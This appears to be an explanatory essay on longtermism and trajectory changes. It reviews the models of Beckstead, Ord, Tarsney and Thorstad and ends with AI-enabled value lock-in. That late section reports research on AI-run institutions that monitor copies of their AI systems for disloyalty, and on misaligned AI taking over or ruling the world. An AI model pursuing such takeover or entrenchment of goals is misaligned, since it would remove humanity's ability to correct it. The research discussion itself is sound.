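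His main historical case is the abolition of slavery. Its significance is obvious, given how many people were enslaved and how they lived. Abolition has lasted well over a century in most of the world, though nobody knows how much longer it will last. It is harder to tell whether it would have happened anyway. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have regarded it as unalterable. A small group of activists in London began campaigning against it in the late 1780s, and the movement spread faster than anyone could have predicted.

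MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who called the British abolition movement "a contingent event that just as easily might never have occurred." Another historian, David Eltis, thought the spread of liberal ideas in northwestern Europe made abolition very likely, since people who believed in equal rights would eventually have to oppose slavery. MacAskill replies that societies can tolerate such inconsistencies for a very long time. Many people today, for example, are outraged by cruelty to dogs while billions of animals suffer on factory farms.

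Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for focusing on people who changed moral opinion and neglecting revolution, war and the payments that bought off slaveowners. The book does not mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. This omission also affects the test, because if enslaved people or armies could have ended slavery without the London campaigners, abolition was less contingent on the campaign than it seems, even if it was not inevitable.

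A technical report shows how much depends on the answer. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define the three factors so that multiplying them gives the value an event adds. Let T be the total time a state of affairs lasts if the event happens, ΔT the part of that time that is due to the event, and ΔV the value the event adds. Then

(ΔV ÷ ΔT) × T × (ΔT ÷ T) = ΔV,

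where the terms on the left are significance, persistence and contingency.

Suppose abolition lasts 10,000 years. If slavery would never have ended without the campaign, the contingency is 1, and the campaign gets credit for all 10,000 years. If slavery would have ended a century later anyway, the contingency is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 0.01. A century without slavery is still an immense benefit, but the campaign, like Edison's work on the light bulb, would not have made a lasting change to the trajectory. We can't rerun history, so evidence about contingency will usually come from arguments like the one between Brown and Eltis. A reasonable person might put the contingency of abolition almost anywhere between 0.01 and 1.

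### How the term narrowed

MacAskill's book has a section called "Trajectory Changes," about moral change and value lock-in. He discusses extinction, the collapse of civilization and long-term stagnation in another section, "Safeguarding Civilisation." A review in City Journal suggests picturing a graph of human existence on which securing our survival makes the line longer. Beckstead would have called securing our survival a trajectory change too, but MacAskill contrasts it with trajectory changes.

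The narrower use predates the book. An April 2021 EA Forum post, *Thoughts on trajectory changes*, quotes a definition from the Forethought Foundation, a research organization. It defines trajectory changes as very long-lasting improvements to the total value achieved at every time, given that no existential catastrophe happens. This excludes preventing a catastrophe, because the definition compares only futures without one.

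These two narrower definitions do not quite match. In MacAskill's book, a permanent world tyranny falls under trajectory changes because it locks in bad values. Under Bostrom's definition it is an existential catastrophe, so preventing it would not be a trajectory change in the Forethought Foundation's sense. But both definitions have an advantage over Beckstead's, because they let people ask whether trajectory changes are better than preventing extinction, as *Beyond Existential Risk* later did. His definition rules out that comparison because it counts preventing extinction as a trajectory change.

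The change also caused confusion. The EA Forum's *Trajectory change* entry, last edited in January 2022, defines a trajectory change as a persistent change to total value "at every point in the long-term future." It then quotes Beckstead's wide definition and counts existential risk reduction as a trajectory change. In the entry's discussion, William Kiely objected that preventing a catastrophe does not seem to fit the first definition. He also imagined a change that makes people worse off for the next few decades but leaves them better prepared for existential risks. He would call that a positive trajectory change, but thought it would not qualify under either the entry or MacAskill's book.

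The answer to the first objection is that if people prevent extinction in 2100, every later year in which civilization survives has some value instead of none. The second objection is more serious. Starting the long-term future after those few decades would not resolve it, because the sacrifice might come later. A reform that made life worse for a century starting in the year 5000 but better for the next thousand centuries would fail a test that requires improvement at every point. It makes more sense to add up the gains and losses over the whole future.

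### Ord's model

Toby Ord developed this approach mathematically in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, which he first posted in July 2023 and which later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. He plots the value of humanity at each moment against time. As on Beckstead's graph of how well things are going, the area under the curve is the value of the whole future, which equals the curve's average height multiplied by how long humanity lasts. The value of any change is the area under the new curve minus the area under the old one.

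Ord's method works only if value can be added up and each part belongs to a particular time. Beckstead's assumption of Period Independence plays a similar role. Ord's curve can represent many views about what is valuable, but not, for example, the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who will ever live.

Suppose humanity will last another million years, and the value of each year rises in a straight line from 1 unit now to 19 units at the end. The average is 10, so the future is worth 10 million units. Ord describes four simple ways to alter such a curve besides reducing risk.

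**Advancements** shift the curve to the left, so that humanity reaches each level sooner. Their value depends on what determines when humanity ends. If an outside event such as an asteroid fixes the date, a one-year advancement removes a year at the present level and adds one at the final level, for a net gain of 19 − 1 = 18 units. But if humanity will destroy itself with some future technology, an advancement may also bring that technology forward by a year. If so, the advancement removes a year at the present level and adds nothing, for a loss of 1 unit.

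The loss becomes a benefit if the present year has negative value. Baum and his co-authors thought this was plausible if the suffering of farm animals is counted. People slaughtered about 68 billion of these animals in 2012. Ord adds that an advancement might also skip a year's worth of danger, as in Beckstead's nuclear war example.

**Speed-ups** make progress permanently faster, which compresses the curve horizontally. With a 1 percent speed-up, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101. If the end date is fixed, humanity reaches the old final level about 9,900 years early and stays at about that level for the remaining time. The final level is about 19 units per year and the average is about 10, so the gain is roughly (19 − 10) × 9,900, or 89,000 units. If the end also comes sooner, humanity has the same history in 9,900 fewer years and loses about 10 × 9,900 = 99,000 units.

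**Gains** raise the curve by the same amount at every time. An extra 0.1 units a year for a million years is worth 100,000 units. Saving a species from extinction might be a gain if its value depends on how long it lasts, so Beckstead's dolphin example would probably count as one.

**Enhancements** raise the curve by the same proportion at every point in time. Making the whole future 1 percent better is worth 0.01 × 10 million = 100,000 units. Ord's examples include better moral understanding and permanently better social structures.

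To compare these with reducing existential risk, Ord assumes that all of the near-term risk occurs now and that a catastrophe would leave the future worth nothing. If the chance of survival is 80 percent, the expected value of the future is 8 million units. Raising the chance to 81 percent adds 100,000 units. The table shows how each benefit changes if the future is ten times longer or every year is ten times better. The end date is fixed, and the first four rows assume that humanity survives the near-term risk.

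| Change | Original future | Ten times longer | Ten times better each year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-year advancement | 18 | 18 | 180 |
| 1 percent speed-up | 89,000 | 890,000 | 890,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 units a year | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 percent enhancement | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Survival raised from 80 to 81 percent | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only speed-ups and enhancements, like risk reduction, grow in value with both the length and the quality of the future. Speed-ups are beneficial only if the end date is fixed and the final level of quality is above the average. If faster progress brings the end forward, the harm also grows with the future's length and quality. Enhancements do not depend on a fixed end date, because they do not change when events happen.

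Advancements compare worst with other changes when the future is long. In the example, a one-year advancement is worth less than a two-in-a-million increase in the chance of survival. Ord thinks an increase of about that size would be much easier to achieve, since advancing everything by a year might take roughly a year's work by everyone alive. The exception is when value grows exponentially until the end, because an advancement then makes every later moment better by the same proportion, as an enhancement does. Ord doubts that value could grow this way for so long, because the resources a civilization could reach by spreading through space would grow much more slowly.

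Ord allows that efforts to speed progress may still be useful, since real projects never speed everything up equally. People might advance defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones, or improve moral values before they become hard to change. He thinks most of the value of work on progress would have to come from such effects for it to compete with reducing existential risk.

Enhancements are the closest rivals to risk reduction, and in the model the better choice is whichever multiplies the value of the future by more. But a change only counts as an enhancement if it would never have happened otherwise. Many apparent speed-ups fail a similar test. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever did it first probably only advanced it. Ord thinks risk reduction passes such tests more easily, because an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition.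 The loss would therefore last, but someone else might have prevented the catastrophe even without a given project.

Ord's four changes are permanent, but he also shows how to model temporary ones. If the 1 percent enhancement in the example lasted only for the first 10,000 years, it would cover a hundredth of humanity's future. It would be worth about 109 units, roughly a thousandth as much as the permanent version, because the curve stays near its lowest point during those years.

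## Doubts that small changes last

As Ord's temporary enhancement shows, a small improvement loses most of its value if it fades early. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it makes a difference for as long as humanity survives. But later generations may abandon a better social norm, or they might have adopted it without the reformers' help. Small changes also take longer to add up. A norm that makes life a millionth better has to last a million years to add one year's worth of value.

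An action's effects "wash out" when they fade until they make no predictable difference to the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020), Christian Tarsney described how this could happen even to successful projects. Reformers might greatly raise the probability that the world has just institutions in 100 years, but barely change the probability that it has them in a million years.

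### Tarsney's model

In the version of the paper later accepted by the journal *Synthese*, Tarsney models an attempt to bring about a state of the world, S, that would not otherwise have occurred. The attempt's value depends on how much better the world is with S, how much the attempt raises the probability of S, how long S would last, and how long the world would otherwise have stayed without it. He calls the last two factors persistence and complement persistence.

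Suppose a campaign wins a law that protects farm animals. A later government might repeal it. Or, if the campaign had failed, another might have succeeded 50 years later. After either event, it no longer matters whether the first campaign succeeded. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that the two kinds together happen at a constant yearly rate, r. The probability that none has happened after t years is then e^(−rt).

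If people never settle other star systems, the expected value of the attempt is

p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r.

Here p is the increase in the probability of S, v is the value S adds each year, and T is the time when Earth becomes uninhabitable. Tarsney sets T at 500 million years and starts counting 1,000 years from now, because he is interested only in the far future. Unless r is extremely small, the result is close to p × v ÷ r, so the difference lasts 1 ÷ r years on average.

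If a small change has a 1 percent chance of being cancelled each year, it lasts 100 years on average and has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. In Beckstead's example, a norm that made life a millionth better was worth 10,000 years of civilization because it lasted for 10 billion years. If the norm lasted 100 years on average, it would be worth a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes.

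Tarsney applies the model to a donor who can spend $1 million on either public health or reducing existential risk. He estimates that the health spending would add 10,000 years of healthy life. For the other option, he assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but its own survival for a thousand years, it would raise its chances by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If civilization produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, each year that the difference lasts is worth

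2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000,000,000 = 0.00012 years of healthy life.

The difference has to last about 83 million years to match the health spending, so r must be below about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding. The annual chance that another intelligent species will evolve on Earth and replace us may alone exceed it.

### Space settlement and small probabilities

The threshold is much easier to meet if people settle other stars. Tarsney's second formula adds the value of those settlements:

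p × ∫₀ᵀ [v + w × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt,

where n(t) is the number of stars that people have settled by time t and w is the yearly value per star. He assumes that settlers spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time. Reducing existential risk now beats the health spending if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one canceling event every 7,400 years. Over much of the range, making such events ten times rarer makes the project about 10,000 times more valuable, because the difference lasts until civilization is far larger.

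A social norm benefits from this growth only if the settlers take it with them and keep it. Tarsney suspects that r is significantly higher for changes to values or institutions than for existential risk, because later people can more easily undo such changes, or make them if we fail to. He accepts that some might last. A constitution might be strong enough to resist bad leaders and flexible enough to survive new circumstances, and some religions have lasted a very long time. But we may not know which features of society can become permanent, or how to make good ones permanent.

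His model does not cover every lasting improvement. Suppose the quality of a society's values goes up or down by one step each century, with equal probability. Reformers who raise it from 2 to 3 also raise its expected level in every later century by one step, although it probably won't stay at 3. A small improvement could therefore have a permanent expected effect without creating a stable state. But if something tends to pull values back toward some usual level, the benefit fades.

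Tarsney's figures for p and v are deliberately low. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much value as Earth does today, the threshold without space settlement would rise to about 0.006 a year. Uncertainty also helps longtermists. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that r is 1 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it is one in a million. The expected duration is

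0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,090 years.

Nearly all of it comes from the less likely possibility.

This reasoning can depend on very small probabilities, a problem Beckstead could not solve. Tarsney assigns a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 to space settlement and, if that happens, 1 in 1,000 to r being no more than one in a million. With these figures alone, the existential risk project is worth at least 47 times as much as the health spending. If he adds a one-in-a-million chance that settlers build vast computers around stars to run happy minds, it is worth over 100 billion times as much. A reviewer suggested that the probability of such a scenario might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considered overconfident. He concludes that the case for longtermism holds if we simply maximize expected value, but that its advantage may depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability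 of 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

### Thorstad's narrower longtermism

David Thorstad argues in *The Scope of Longtermism* that few decisions resemble the prevention of extinction. He thinks that for a few decisions the best option may be one whose expected long-run benefits are greater than the short-run effects of any alternative, but he gives three reasons why this is false for many others.

One doubt is that very large long-run effects may be too improbable to matter. If an effect ten times as large is always a tenth as likely, each size of effect adds the same amount to the expected value, and the total can become enormous. If an effect ten times as large is only a hundredth as likely, the largest effects add almost nothing. Thorstad calls this second pattern "rapid diminution" and expects it to be common because few actions make a large, persistent difference.

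Possible good and bad effects may also cancel out. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent, and we can't be sure which would be worse. Thorstad calls this kind of cancellation "washing out". It differs from the fading that Tarsney models, because an effect could last forever without anyone being able to tell in advance whether it would be good. Duncan Webb's *Formalising the "Washing Out Hypothesis"* (2021) models someone whose information about a project becomes less reliable the further ahead they look. If the information becomes unreliable quickly enough, even a project with everlasting effects can be worth less than one that helps people now.

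Thorstad's last reason is that people can choose only among options they know about. There may be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment for blindness, on particular days, would greatly improve the course of history. But no donor could find them, so a donor who wants to prevent blindness has to choose among a few ordinary charities. Beckstead had suggested that the ripple effects of curing a blind child could matter more than the cure itself. Thorstad replies that one child is unlikely to alter a nation's long-run development, and might grow up to make it worse.

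Thorstad's example of a decision that avoids these problems is the US government's funding of the Spaceguard Survey, which found about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide for $70 million. Extinction would last, astronomers can predict orbits, and Congress knew what it could fund. He puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life, using a low estimate of 10¹³ future lives. But the probabilities he gives (one such impact every 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that it causes extinction) imply about $42,000 per life, more than the several thousand dollars good health charities need to save one. On many larger estimates of the future population, the survey would still be the better choice.

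Thorstad became more confident over time. In 2021 he wrote that the scope of longtermism "may be narrower" than many longtermists suppose. In the version accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, he calls it "far narrower" and says longtermists have to show, case by case, that these problems are absent or can be overcome.

One reply is that good and bad effects rarely cancel exactly, and a slight imbalance could matter if the stakes are high enough. Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, accepts this and therefore makes a stronger claim, that we have no justified opinion about which actions will have good effects in a billion years. He imagines a nuclear war with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. If it frightened the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2 percent a century to 1.9 percent, humanity's chance of surviving for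 10,000 years would rise from 13.3 to 14.0 percent. He uses this example to argue that people can easily invent such stories but have no good way to evaluate them. This also applies to stories about how today's reforms will shape a distant civilization, which usually involve more steps than the story of an asteroid impact.

### Evidence from history

Thorstad cites economists' research on how long the effects of the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam lasted. About half a century later, researchers found no statistically significant differences between the most and least heavily bombed areas on standard measures such as population, poverty and consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their prewar populations by the mid-1950s.

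Other effects seem to have lasted longer. Thorstad mentions evidence that the African slave trade reduced economic performance and trust between people in the regions it hit hardest. He warns that many such findings are controversial, that only a few dozen exist, and that most of the events studied also did immediate harm or good on a similar scale. The slave trade, for example, was a catastrophe for its victims, apart from any later effects.

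The bombing studies are good evidence that local economies can recover from terrible destruction, but weaker evidence about the changes Beckstead had in mind. Bombs kill people and destroy buildings, but survivors may rebuild under the same laws and customs. A change to those laws or customs might be harder to reverse.

Even much better data could not show whether a change will last for millions of years. If a norm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being cancelled each year, it has a 67 percent chance of surviving for 400 years, compared with 99.96 percent if the yearly chance is one in a million. Seeing a norm survive that long therefore favors the lower rate by only about 1.5 to 1, although the expected durations are 1,000 years and a million years. If historians found 100 independent norms that had all lasted for 400 years, they could reasonably rule out rates above about 1 in 13,000 a year,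 but not rates just below that.

Historians are also more likely to study norms that survived than norms that disappeared. The future may differ from the past, since new technology could make institutions easier to overthrow or easier to preserve. For the same reasons, evidence that most effects fade within a century cannot rule out the possibility that a few never fade.

### Continuing risk

Even an improvement that lasts as long as humanity will be worth little if humanity does not last long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of future centuries is

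v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

In this model, halving this century's extinction risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, although people usually assume that prevention is more valuable when the risk is high. Cutting the risk from 20 to 10 percent raises the chance of surviving the century by 10 percentage points, but a civilization that survives can expect only about five centuries of value, including this one. The gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 centuries. Cutting the risk from 2 to 1 percent raises the chance of survival by only one point, but a surviving civilization can expect about 50 centuries of value, so the gain is again 0.5 centuries. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century of value.

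Thorstad thinks continuing risk should also greatly reduce the value of other efforts to improve the long-term future, though he leaves the details to later work. In his simple model, making the whole future 1 percent better is worth about 10 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent a century, but only 0.04 centuries if it is 20 percent. At the higher risk, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth nearly the same, 0.05 centuries. High continuing risk therefore makes both preventing extinction and improving the future in other ways less valuable compared with helping people now, but it gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

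In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) shows how much this can affect an estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated, by one of several methods, that spending $250 billion on protection against biological threats would save a year of life for every $18 to $50. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20 percent a century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life.

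He also points out that surviving for a billion years means getting through ten million centuries. Beckstead's estimate of 10 billion expected years assumes at least a 1 percent chance of surviving that long. If the risk were the same every century, it would have to be below about one in 2 million to allow that chance. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

### A later, safer period

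Most longtermists who think the current risk is high do not expect it to stay high. They think we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", which will end if people learn to control their most dangerous technologies. Thorstad agrees that reducing risk today could be extremely valuable in such a period, but only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterward is very low. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, assuming the risk stays at 20 percent for the rest of the dangerous period.

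| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more patient. Thorstad says Ord gives too few details to explain such a large fall in risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that people will spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the risk that worries longtermists comes from new technology.

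Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord attributes only a tiny part of the total risk to natural causes. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would be safe from an engineered disease or a hostile superintelligence that had already conquered Earth. Settlements many light-years apart might protect people, but establishing them would take many millennia. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that AI could end the dangerous period.

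Given these objections, a safer period is far from certain, but even a small chance of one may be enough to give the future a high expected value. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the risk per century stays at 20 percent forever and a 1 percent chance that it falls to one in a million after two centuries. The future is worth four centuries in the first case and about 640,000 in the second, so its expected value is about 6,400 centuries. Beckstead's estimate of a long future also depended on the possibility of such a low risk.

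The reply works better for preventing extinction than for improving a norm. Helping humanity survive the dangerous period makes the safe period possible, and that benefit continues whether or not later generations keep any particular norm. A reform made today has to last through both periods. If people would abandon it within a few centuries, a longer future adds nothing to its value.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

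Greaves and Tarsney distinguish minimal longtermism from a second view that people often treat as the same. According to minimal longtermism, philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources toward existential risks from technology, for the sake of the far future. This could be true even if nothing else reliably improved the far future and most decisions had no important effect on it.

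Expansive longtermism goes further, claiming that there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, that effects on it are the main consideration in nearly every choice, and that this would remain true for decades even if people devoted more than half of the world's income to improving it. One argument for this view is that economic growth, education and social norms probably all affect the far future at least slightly, and almost everything people do affects one of them. A nutritious breakfast, for example, might make someone more productive. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows whether such weak effects would outweigh the immediate ones.

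They are also very uncertain about attempts to improve values and institutions permanently. Enormous numbers of people have tried to influence both for thousands of years, and unlike extinction, such improvements have no clear mechanism to make them last. They find a stronger case for hastening space settlement and for investing money so that later philanthropists can spend it. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) are more optimistic about institutions. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, they argue that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

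Beckstead's main conclusion, that the trajectory matters most, needs only minimal longtermism, because a few good opportunities to prevent extinction would be enough to support it. His advice to look beyond existential risk also needs part of the expansive view, since people must be able to find other ways to improve the far future that will last. It does not require far-future effects to decide everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast. His suggestion that ripple effects could determine which lives to save comes much closer to the full expansive view, and it is the part of his work that would be weakened most if small effects wash out.

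## AI values and lock-in

Greaves and Tarsney saw no clear mechanism that would make better values or institutions last. Other writers think advanced AI could provide one. In their view, the goals people give AI systems, and the goals of whoever controls those systems, could shape civilization for millions of years even if nobody dies. Their work has made AI the main example of a trajectory change other than extinction.

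Beckstead spoke at an effective altruism conference in Oxford in July 2014. In a comment on the EA Forum, he explained that his talk had recommended classing AI under "long-term technological/cultural path dependence/lock in" instead of global catastrophic risk, though this had not been his main point.

People who class AI as a global catastrophic risk mainly ask whether it could cause a disaster, while those who class it under lock-in also ask what AI systems will try to achieve, and for whom, if everyone survives. Beckstead's toy example of a slightly flawed AI that leaves the future 1 percent worse fits only under lock-in.

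He did not explain in the comment why the effects of AI would last. Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, admitted the same gap in his own argument. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it.

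### What lock-in means

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* that if people had artificial general intelligence (AGI), they could build institutions that would pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They say much less about whether anyone would build such institutions.

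On their definition, a feature of the future becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from quite uncertain to much less uncertain. Suppose two alliances with different constitutions are competing to govern the world, each with an even chance of winning. If one wins and its constitution then has a 99 percent chance of lasting, the victory has locked in the constitution. Value lock-in happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much narrower range than before and are unlikely to adopt values outside it.

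Under this definition, lock-in can occur even if change remains possible. For example, a dictator could be free to reform a country but never want to. Ord had defined lock-in by whether a civilization could still change its key features, which is hard to judge if its rulers are AI systems designed to dislike certain changes.

### How an AI-run institution could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument suggests that the founders of a world government would have to solve five problems to guarantee free elections forever.

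A written constitution preserves only a little of what its writers thought. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about moral problems that later technology created. With AGI, the people writing a constitution could discuss hundreds of difficult cases with an AI system until it understood what they meant by a free election, then save a copy of it. If scientists had learned to emulate human brains on computers, they could also save copies of themselves. Later officials could start up a saved mind and ask it to judge a new case.

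**Copying it without errors.** Computers can store several copies of the same data and restore any damaged copy from the majority. If each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each check, the chance that at least two copies out of three are wrong is about

3 × 0.001² = 3 in 1 million.

With five copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 1 in 100 million. Better methods need less storage, and similar methods can correct errors in calculations. These methods all rely on errors being independent, which they would not be if an earthquake destroyed a whole data center, so the founders would keep copies in many parts of the world.

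Nobody yet knows how to reliably build AI systems that share the founders' goal, but the founders would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. They could make do with AI at about the human level, ban rival systems instead of having to keep up with them, and accept small differences between their values and the AI's. If people never solve even this version, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so failure would probably not return us to ordinary politics.

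An AI system has to learn about a changing world to be useful, and what it learns might alter its goals. To guard against this, the institution could restart the original version for important decisions. It could also brief several copies differently, then have them discuss the case and vote. AI supervisors could check the work of systems that had learned more, test copies of them in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. If some argument repeatedly changed the systems' goals, a sufficiently conservative institution could keep them from hearing it, or forbid philosophical inquiry altogether.

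**Enforcing lock-in.** Past governments needed people to fight, keep order and produce food and energy. Soldiers changing sides or workers going on strike could not bring down an institution whose AI systems did all this. Its AI systems could also watch for rebels. In 2022, renting computer hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, assigning one AI to watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect the cost to fall enormously and think that much surveillance would probably be unnecessary. The institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or rival armies, or from settling space beyond its control. It could still let people vote to change how it governed.

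#### What could still bring it down

Most natural disasters would be less dangerous to such an institution than to us. An asteroid or volcano could destroy crops by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, but AI systems could run on nuclear power. The brightening Sun will end complex life on Earth in one or two billion years, so to last longer than that, the institution would have to spread to other stars.

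The main outside threat to lock-in is an alien civilization, which might already be the stronger one when the two meet. Models of how common aliens are suggest that this meeting would not happen for billions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are also uncertain about cybersecurity, since one successful attack might do more damage in a world with centralized power than in a divided one. Eventually the universe will run out of usable resources.

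They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up all progress could avoid most sources of change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid and those about alignment and drift less certain.

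If they are right, lock-in could address the worry that small changes fade. An institution that lasted a million years on average would have about a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year. That is far below 0.000135 (135 in a million), the rate at which Tarsney's model began to favor the far future if people settle other stars. But only the changes that became part of the institution would last that long.

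History gives little direct evidence against this possibility, because past governments fell or changed for reasons that might not apply. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. New leaders changed policy in the Soviet Union and China after old ones died, but AI systems need not die. Aging may matter less than it seems, though. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without it. Lasting rule would also require removing most of the other causes of a dictator's fall.

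### MacAskill's wider case

MacAskill brought value lock-in to general readers in *What We Owe the Future*. He compared the present to molten glass, which a glassblower can still shape but which will soon set into something that may be beautiful or deformed. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) says this comparison relies on a contentious claim about history, "early plasticity, later rigidity." MacAskill thought AI might bring the rigid period. A ruling group could build AI systems with goals close to its own, specify the future it wanted and have an AI bring it about, or perhaps upload its members' minds to computers. If one ideology came to rule the world this way, no competing ideology would remain to replace it.

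He developed the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought. Instead of relying on the word "lock-in," he looked for effects that could easily have been different, that would last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. AI-enforced constitutions are his first example, and he adds other ways in which people could gain much more control over later generations:

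- **Living indefinitely.** If Stalin had been able to train AI systems that closely imitated his personality, he could have filled the government, police and army with copies of himself.
- **Designing successors.** Most future minds will probably be digital, and their makers could choose what they want. A dictatorship would not have to spy on citizens whom it had designed to support it. Even without a dictator, each generation could make the next one share its moral opinions, and people would lose the fresh views that newcomers now bring.
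- **Changing themselves.** People might gain the ability to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could choose unshakable faith, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to fix their political opinions permanently.

MacAskill also expects fewer disruptions once people have invented nearly everything they can, because new technology would no longer destabilize governments and advanced AI would help rulers avoid mistakes.

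#### From ten years to a million

Lock-in could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity."

Seventeen such periods would together last about 1.3 million years. If the government had a 90 percent chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all would be 0.9¹⁷, or about 17 percent, and it would almost certainly fall eventually. If its chance of failure started at 10 percent but halved with each period, the government would have about an 81 percent chance of surviving all 17, and nearly the same chance of lasting indefinitely. The argument therefore depends on rulers becoming steadily better at holding power, which AI might make possible but few governments have managed.

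The process could also preserve good values. MacAskill suggests that if the United States led the development of superintelligence and the resulting institutions enforced liberal principles, the framers of the US Constitution would have influenced the very long-run future. Beckstead had used the Constitution as an example of a change that tends to reinforce itself. However, the framers could not have known that AI would preserve their work, so the example is better evidence that influence can last than that people can plan it.

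MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, which measures how widely possible futures differ. He thinks most of this reduction will come from events other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. He gives no calculation for the estimate, which depends heavily on his view that AGI will probably arrive within decades. He cites a 2025 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045. In a summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, he estimated a more than one-in-three chance that an "intelligence explosion," or runaway AI progress, will begin within ten years.

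#### Who gets the stars

*Beyond Existential Risk* names AI-enforced institutions and the division of space as the two most plausible routes to lock-in, and considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. The argument about space assumes that defending a star system would be much easier than attacking it, so whoever settled one first could keep it. Attackers would have to cross light-years to hit their targets, while defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted.

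If nobody can take a star system by force, later generations could not correct an unfair division of space unless the owners agreed. That would strengthen Beckstead's tentative suggestion to Vance that a bad division could do lasting harm.

According to MacAskill's essay, the division could happen soon after an intelligence explosion. Launching small spacecraft toward every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. But this argument is more speculative than the one about institutions. As MacAskill notes, castles and trenches also favored defenders until someone invented a way past them. Nobody knows which side the most advanced possible weapons would favor. A group could also keep its territory but change its values, in which case space settlement would lock in borders but not what people did inside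 them.

### Three cases

A misaligned AI takeover, a permanent human dictatorship and a society with slightly worse values could all last through these mechanisms. The table gives each an invented value on a scale where the best future we could realistically hope for is worth 100. It also shows whether each is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition and whether it is a trajectory change in the narrow sense, which excludes existential catastrophes. All three are trajectory changes in Beckstead's wide sense.

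| Case | Value | Existential catastrophe? | Narrow trajectory change? |
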